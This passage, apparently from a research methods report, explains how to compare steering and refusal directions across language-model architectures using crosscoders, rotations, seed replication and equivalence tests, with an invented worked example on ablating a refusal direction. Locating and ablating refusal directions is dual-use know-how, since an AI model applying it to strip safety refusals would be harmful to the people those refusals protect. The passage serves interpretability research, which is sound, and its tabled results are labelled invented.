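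This shows that the crosscoder related the two spaces usefully, but not how accurately. Suppose all ten features have a cosine of 0.3 with v. Their average also has a cosine of about 0.3 with v if they are nearly parallel to one another, but 0.95 if they are perpendicular. The experimenter can measure how closely the average matches v by averaging the same ten decoder vectors in A, with the same weights, and computing the cosine with v. If this is only 0.5, a poor result in B may come from the dictionary rather than a difference between the models.

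The translation should start from A's vector alone. Running bird questions through the crosscoder and adding up the active features' decoder vectors in B would largely reproduce B's own direction, because the encoder also receives B's activations.

### Earlier comparisons of models with the same training data

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the features of a transformer and a state-space model before anyone had used crosscoders across architectures. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share a tokenizer and a training corpus. They then recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens, and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature with the most similar pattern of activity. This method needs no map between the two models' activation spaces, because it compares when features are active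 rather than which way their vectors point.

| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from a new autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Features from a Pythia model with another training seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba features | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 beyond the effect of changing the seed. The true difference may be larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidate features to match. Most of the best matches were simple features that respond to single tokens, which any model of the same text would need. Features for more complex ideas matched less well, both between architectures and between seeds. Wang and colleagues did not test whether matching features have the same causal effect.

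Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth, so layer 6 of Pythia's 12 corresponded to about layer 12 of Mamba's 24. This supports comparing models at equal relative depths.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, come closest to using a crosscoder on matched models. They trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens, a dense transformer and a mixture of experts that used the same number of parameters per token. Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 features specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. They trained each architecture only once, so the difference between the two model-specific counts could be due to the seed.

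Chaudhari and colleagues' first crosscoder classified many features as shared although their two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero, and they concluded that it overestimated how much the models had in common. But even a truly shared feature should have a cosine near zero in two separately trained models, because the models' coordinates are unrelated. To fix the problem, they forced some shared features to have the same decoder vector in both models. This makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy, which still have nearly the same coordinates. For separately trained arms, the experimenter would first have to rotate one space onto the other. The mismatch in coordinates may also explain why settings from work on fine-tuned models gave them poor reconstructions.

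### Feeding in several residual streams

A crosscoder can take any number of activation sets, so each stream of a model with hyper-connections can be a separate set. Comparing a four-stream model with the baseline would require five sets, one from the baseline and four from the streams. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a crosscoder that treats each layer of one model as a separate set, with its own encoder and decoder. *fmxcoders* (2026) uses eight layers, with 16,384 features and 64 active per token.

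Without rescaling, the four streams would contribute more to the loss than the baseline's single stream. If the baseline's activations have length L, scaling each stream to length L/2 gives the four concatenated streams length L as well. The relative decoder norm should also use the length of the four concatenated decoder vectors. A feature with a vector of length 0.5 in every stream then has length 1, whereas adding the four lengths would give 2 and make the feature seem to belong mostly to the multi-stream model. The sparsity penalty should use the concatenated length too, because adding the lengths would discourage features that span several streams.

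Translating a direction into this model gives four vectors, one per stream, so the earlier rules for flattened directions apply. The main comparison is simpler with the weighted average of the streams that a layer receives, because an ordinary rotation or a two-model crosscoder will then work.

### A procedure for matched arms

Matched arms avoid much of the preparation that released models require. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to line up tokens from different tokenizers, for example by pairing "1989" in one model with the last piece of "198" and "9" in the other. Arms with the same tokenizer already have one activation each for every token. The comparison can then proceed as follows:

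1. Choose layers at the same fraction of depth, at the same position within the block.
2. Collect paired activations on neutral text, and keep some of it for testing the maps.
3. Fit a rotation and a free linear map in both directions, and report the variance each explains on the test text.
4. Train a crosscoder on the same activations, after scaling both arms to equal typical length.
5. Do the same for pairs of baseline models with different training seeds.
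6. Carry arm A's direction into arm B by each method.
7. Compute its cosine with B's own direction.
8. Ablate the carried direction in B and steer with it, then compare the effects with those of B's own direction.

Directions differ somewhat even between two seeds of one architecture, so the baseline pairs set the reference level. If arms with the same seed number start with some identical weights, as suggested for the training recipe, their coordinates may stay partly aligned. The comparison between arms should therefore also use different seeds, such as seed 1 of the baseline with seed 2 of the state-space model. Otherwise, the shared starting weights could make two architectures seem more alike than two runs of the same one.

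Five seeds per arm give 10 baseline pairs and 20 pairs of different seeds between two arms. An experimenter can fit rotations for all of them, since each takes only one decomposition of a 768 × 768 matrix. Crosscoders take more compute. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compared training checkpoints of language models, needed about six hours on one A100 processor for each pair and about twelve for three checkpoints at once. An experimenter could therefore train crosscoders for only a few pairs of each kind, with several crosscoder seeds per pair (*Crosscoding Through Time* used three). The paper also measured how much a model's loss rises when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The rise was smaller in less trained models because their loss was already high, so this measure of crosscoder quality compares arms most fairly when their losses are equal.

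If activations on neutral text hardly vary along the refusal direction, the fit barely constrains where that direction should map, and the transported vector may be wrong even if the models agree. Adding harmless chat prompts on other topics would help. The baseline pairs reveal any remaining problem, since a poorly determined map also fails between two seeds. Murphy and Brostow's word vectors provide a second way to fit the rotation without concept prompts, because all the arms share a vocabulary.

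The causal tests need controls that go through the same map. A random direction from A shows how much of the effect any mapped vector would have, and a rotation fitted on shuffled text shows whether the pairing matters. Steering should compare the mapped and native directions at equal KL divergence.

The invented results below show why both the cosine and the causal effect are necessary.

| Direction carried from a baseline model to | Cosine with the target's own direction | Share of its ablation effect |
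|---|---|---|
| A baseline model with another seed | 0.80 | 70% |
| A state-space model | 0.78 | 68% |
| A model with hyper-connections | 0.45 | 65% |

The baseline's direction matches the state-space model's about as well as it matches a second baseline seed's. Without the second seed for comparison, a cosine of 0.80 might have looked like an imperfect match. In the model with hyper-connections, ablating the carried direction removes only about 20% of the component along the native direction (0.45²), yet it has 65% of the effect. Refusal in that model must therefore depend on more than its extracted direction, and the next step would be to repeat the comparison with subspaces of two or three dimensions.

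## Seeds, sample size and reading the results

A difference between two arms means little unless the experimenter knows how much runs of the same arm differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after ablation one baseline run still refuses 10% of 1,000 bird questions and one state-space run refuses 20%. If each prompt counts as a separate observation, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the 10-point gap looks far too large to be chance. But if runs of a single architecture vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, two baseline runs would differ by 10 points or more over a third of the time. Adding prompts would only make the estimates for these two models more precise. Learning about the architectures takes more training runs, because the run is the unit of replication.

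Checkpoints from one run are not replicates either. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) counts a gain as stable if its average over the later checkpoints exceeds its standard deviation across them. This rules out a momentary fluctuation, but all the checkpoints share whatever was unusual about their run. The researchers used three seeds only for their main comparison.

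Refusal varies a lot between training runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often 150 models, each with 1 billion parameters, failed to refuse harmful prompts. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 data mixes, then gave each pretrained model the same safety training with two different seeds. A single model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its data mix by 3.44 points, about as much as the data mixes differed from one another. When they compared two mixes using one model from each, the result reversed the order of the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Comparing two architectures with one run each carries the same risk.

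### Where the variation comes from

Pretraining runs vary in both initialization and data order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens five times for each row of this table.

| What varied | Standard deviation of the final loss |
|---|---|
| Initialization and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initialization only | 0.0076 |
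| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources had independent, additive effects, varying both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105. The measured 0.0082 suggests that either source alone could produce nearly all the variation. But with only five runs per row, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

Repeating a pretraining run with the same initialization and data order does not reproduce the same model. Chang and colleagues recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 prompts, then correlated these rates between models trained on their main data mix. The correlation was 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run and 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds. Repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because small differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic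 grow during training. Sharing only the initialization or only the data order made no detectable difference.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar result for Pythia-160M, retrained with its original seed and code version but on 8 processors instead of 32. The study measures how readily one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data. Transfer between the original and the retrained copy was only about as strong as between models trained from the same initialization on the same data in a different order. Seed 3 of the baseline and seed 3 of a state-space arm are therefore unlikely to have much in common, even if their loss curves share small bumps.

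Fine-tuning also adds variation. In Chang and colleagues' models, the data mix explained 49% of the variance in average refusal behaviour, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. A matched experiment uses one data mix, so by these figures about 63% of the remaining variance would come from pretraining and 37% from fine-tuning, though the estimates are imprecise. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), refusal rates for two fine-tuning seeds of Qwen3-8B differed by up to 4.1 points on political requests and up to 8.0 points on harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark.

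Fine-tuning each pretrained model twice and averaging the results reduces this noise and takes little compute. If the total standard deviation is 0.08 and divides as above, two fine-tuning seeds lower it to 0.072, but the two fine-tuned copies still count as one run.

The prompts used to extract a direction also matter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares steering vectors from small sets of prompt pairs with one from 500 pairs. For most of 36 datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Adding pairs does not remove the effect of prompt format. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, and the vectors often pointed in different directions, although no type clearly steered better than the others. Using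 the same prompts in every arm prevents differences in format from favouring one architecture by accident, but repeating the analysis with a second format would show whether the conclusion depends on the first.

Keeping only the prompts that every run handles correctly can discard many of them when there are many runs, because different runs fail on different prompts. If each of 20 runs independently mishandled 3% of the prompts, only 54% would remain. A looser rule, such as keeping prompts that at least 90% of the runs in each arm handle correctly, discards far fewer.

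Crosscoders also vary between training runs. The closest measurement is for sparse autoencoders. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features in a 512-feature dictionary had a match in an autoencoder trained with another seed, but only 54.5% did in a 32,768-feature dictionary. Averaging each translated direction over several crosscoders reduces this noise, but it doesn't increase the number of language models tested.

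### PolyPythias and runs that go wrong

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained the Pythia transformer with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). These 45 new runs, together with the originals, give ten per size. Each seed changes the initialization and the way documents are packed into batches. Benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, but the models often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

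Two runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers whose loss spiked during training and whose accuracy dropped suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues identified them by looking for accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. This rule works with ten seeds but can never flag a run when there are only five, because one of n values can lie at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their average, which is 1.79 when n = 5.

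Experimenters with five seeds need a different rule for excluding runs, based only on the loss and written down before training. For example, they could replace any run whose final loss is more than 0.05 above its arm's median, and report the results with and without that run. Excluding a run because its direction looks odd would remove the variation they are trying to measure.

Before training anything, an experimenter can also use PolyPythias as a pilot study, measuring ablation efficacy for a sentiment direction in all ten runs at 160 million parameters to estimate the standard deviation between runs. The experimenter should not use the separate "weight-seed" checkpoints to isolate initialization, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that they vary neither initialization nor data order. For refusal, a pilot could use the safety-trained models that Chang and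 colleagues have released at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. All of these models are transformers, so results could still vary more between runs of a new architecture.

### Stable loss does not mean stable directions

A small spread in loss is a poor guide to the spread in other measurements, and the spread in loss itself varies between studies. Kim and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.0082, about nine times the 0.0009 that Alimaskina and colleagues found for their smaller hyper-connection model, perhaps because Kim and colleagues repeated a small dataset many times.

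*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) provides direct evidence on directions from nine PolyPythias runs with 70 million parameters. At every site from layer 2 onwards, a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed's activations reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than predicting their average would. After a fitted rotation, it explained 85–99% of the variance, so most of the mismatch was a change of coordinates. But individual features still did not match well. After rotation, the correlation between a feature's activations on the same text in two seeds averaged only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the site.

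McCann also took difference-in-means vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one seed and added them, without rotation, to the other seeds. The vectors changed next-token probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much there as in the original seed, measured by KL divergence. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence does not show which way a behaviour moved, so the vectors may have been only arbitrary disturbances in the other seeds.

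One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. Matched decoder vectors from different seeds had average cosines above 0.9 before any rotation, whereas the best matches between randomly rotated 512-dimensional spaces should be below about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and changed little during training. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, so its figures need replication. Chang and colleagues make the corresponding comparison for refusal in an appendix, across pretraining runs on the same data.

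### How many runs an experiment needs

Let s be the standard deviation of ablation efficacy between runs, and n the number of seeds per arm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two arms extends

t × s × √(2/n)

on either side of the measured difference, where t comes from Student's distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. With an invented s of 0.08 and five seeds, t is 2.306 and the half-width is 2.306 × 0.08 × 0.632 ≈ 0.12. With three seeds, t rises to 2.776 and the half-width to 0.18. An experimenter with three seeds who measures efficacies of 0.85 and 0.70 cannot rule out that the architectures are equal.

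Adding prompts helps much less than adding runs. If the standard deviation of 0.08 includes a measurement error of 0.03 from using 200 test prompts, an unlimited number of prompts would reduce the standard deviation to 0.074 and the half-width from 0.117 to 0.108. Adding a sixth seed per arm instead would reduce the half-width to 0.103.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Small experiments often find no significant difference because they have too little statistical power to detect one. If the true difference in efficacy is 0.15, an experiment with three seeds per arm misses it about 60% of the time. Readers might mistake the resulting "no significant difference between architectures" for evidence that the direction generalises, even though training fewer models makes that result more likely when a real difference exists.

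An equivalence test requires evidence that the arms are alike. The experimenter chooses a margin in advance, the largest difference that would be negligible in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

With five seeds, the standard error is 0.08 × 0.632 = 0.0506 and the t value for a 90% interval is 1.860, so the half-width is 0.094. For a margin of 0.15, the measured difference must therefore lie within 0.15 − 0.094 = 0.056 of zero. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of seeds. Its last column assumes the true difference is exactly zero.

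| Seeds per arm | 95% half-width | Largest difference that passes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.011 | about 30% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.056 | about 70% |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.088 | about 98% |

Three seeds are nearly useless for this purpose, because even identical architectures would usually fail the test. Five are a reasonable minimum at this level of noise, and ten are feasible for models of 150 million parameters.

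A statistically significant difference can also pass the equivalence test. With ten seeds, a measured difference of 0.08 has a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.155, which excludes zero, and a 90% interval from 0.018 to 0.142, which lies inside the margin. The architectures then differ, but by less than the experimenter had decided would matter.

### Pairing runs by seed

Subtracting matched runs before averaging can remove a lot of noise. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares two stages of training across five seeds by computing the gain within each seed. The average gain was 0.089 with a standard deviation of 0.010, which gives a 95% interval of 0.089 ± 0.012. Pairing makes sense there because both scores for a seed come from the same line of training.

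Pairing is right for comparing two directions in the same model, or a trained model with a version that has had its LayerNorm removed. Two architectures with the same seed number share much less. With five seeds, pairing halves the degrees of freedom from eight to four, which raises the critical t value from 2.306 to 2.776. Pairing therefore narrows the confidence interval only if the paired results correlate at more than 1 − (2.306/2.776)² ≈ 0.31. With no correlation, the half-width would grow from 0.12 to 0.14. An unpaired comparison is the better default between arms, because Chang and colleagues found no detectable benefit from a shared data order even within one architecture.

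### Several directions and many tests

Measuring four directions in each of five runs gives 20 numbers per arm, but they aren't independent, because all four directions may be weak in a run that trained badly. The directions are repeated measures on the same run, so the simplest correct analysis is to average them within each run and then compare the five averages from one arm with the five from the other.

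Averaging still helps. If each direction's efficacy has a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs and any two directions correlate at 0.5, the average of four has a standard deviation of

0.08 × √((1 + 3 × 0.5)/4) ≈ 0.063,

and the half-width falls from 0.12 to 0.09. Treating all 20 numbers as independent would give 0.05, which is much too narrow. The average can also conceal an architecture that weakens refusal and strengthens sentiment, so each direction needs its own result as well.

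Reporting many results also raises the chance of a false positive. Three new arms, four directions and three measures (ablation, steering and correspondence) make 36 comparisons with the baseline. If there were no true differences, about two comparisons would still reach the 5% significance level by chance, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 84%.

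The experimenter can limit this by naming one primary measure in advance, such as average ablation efficacy, which leaves three tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. All 36 individual comparisons are then exploratory, and the experimenter can use them to choose what to test next.

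Equivalence tests need the same correction if the experimenter would report whichever arms pass, but a claim that the direction survives all three changes needs no correction because it requires every arm to pass.

Ten runs, five per arm, give 45 pairwise cosines, but these are not independent, because one unusual run affects every pair that includes it. A permutation test accounts for this by reassigning whole runs. The experimenter computes the average cosine within arms minus the average between arms, then repeats the calculation for every way of splitting the ten runs into two groups of five. There are 126 such splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three seeds per arm there are only ten splits, so even perfect separation gives p = 0.1.

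### From a pattern of results to a claim

Four results determine which claims an experiment supports: whether an arm's own direction controls the behaviour, whether that direction is at the same site as in the baseline, whether a direction carried over from the baseline matches the arm's own, and whether any difference exceeds the variation between seeds. The claims are existence, recovery, control and correspondence, from the first section. In the table, "within seed variation" means that the result passed an equivalence test.

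| Arm's own direction | Site | Direction carried from the baseline | Difference from the baseline | Claims supported | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Same | Matches | Within seed variation | All four | Repeat at a second model size |
| Works | Only elsewhere | Matches | Beyond seeds at the fixed site, within them after an equal search | All four, but recovery only with a search | Train an arm that isolates the suspected cause of the move |
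| Works | Same | Does not match | Beyond seeds for correspondence only | Existence, recovery, control | Fit a free linear map, then compare subspaces |
| Works weakly | Same | Matches | Beyond seeds for control | Existence, recovery, correspondence | Compare at equal loss, then ablate two to five dimensions |
| Has no effect, but a probe reads the concept | Any | Has no effect | Beyond seeds for control | Existence | Ablate more dimensions and refit the probe |
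| Has no effect, and no probe reads the concept | None found | Has no effect | Beyond seeds for both | None | Check the behaviour, then train longer or plant a concept |
| Any | Any | Any | Too uncertain to tell | Only those whose own tests passed | Train more seeds in both arms |

The column on carried directions is informative only if directions also carry over between baseline seeds. The results may show a pattern that isn't in the table, but each claim still depends on its own test.

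### A worked example

An invented experiment on the bird refusal compares five baseline runs with five state-space runs at equal loss. All ten refuse 93–97% of bird questions, and no ablation raises the loss on neutral text by more than the agreed 0.05 nats. The fixed site is the middle layer at the first template token after the question. The search covers five layers and the first four template tokens. The experimenter has set margins of 0.15 for efficacy and 0.10 for cosines.

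| Ablation efficacy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, fixed site | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| State-space, fixed site | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| State-space, after search | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

At the fixed site, the difference is 0.29. The standard deviation, pooled over the two arms, is 0.085, which gives a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.41. The p-value is below 0.001, so the result would remain significant even after correction for 36 tests. An experimenter who stopped here would report that the state-space architecture weakens the refusal direction.

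The search selects the fixed site again in every baseline run, so the baseline's figures do not change. In every state-space run, it selects the same layer but moves to the second template token. The difference falls to 0.03, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.074. The 90% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.12, inside the margin of 0.15, so control passes the equivalence test. The direction has moved by one token with no meaningful loss of effect.

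To test correspondence, the experimenter fits rotations on neutral text between all 45 pairs of runs and compares the directions that the search selected. The average cosine is 0.80 between baseline runs, 0.78 between state-space runs and 0.74 between the arms. The gap between the within-arm mean and the between-arm mean is therefore 0.79 − 0.74 = 0.05. In the permutation test, 32 of the 126 splits give a gap at least this large, so p = 0.25, which is not evidence of a match. Recalculating the gap with each run left out in turn gives a 90% interval of −0.03 to 0.13, which crosses the margin of 0.10.

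The results fit the second row of the table except for correspondence, which falls under the last row. The experiment supports existence and control. It also supports recovery, provided the protocol includes the search. It does not establish whether the two architectures use the same direction.

One useful follow-up is to add an attention arm with the same short convolution as the state-space layers. The one-token shift suggests that this convolution is responsible, and if it is, the new arm should show the same shift. Another is to run more seeds to settle correspondence. If the gap stayed at 0.05, the half-width of its interval would have to fall from 0.08 to below 0.05, which would take about (0.08/0.05)² × 5 ≈ 13 runs per arm. This would add 16 runs in total, fewer than the 20 in the four-arm design described earlier.
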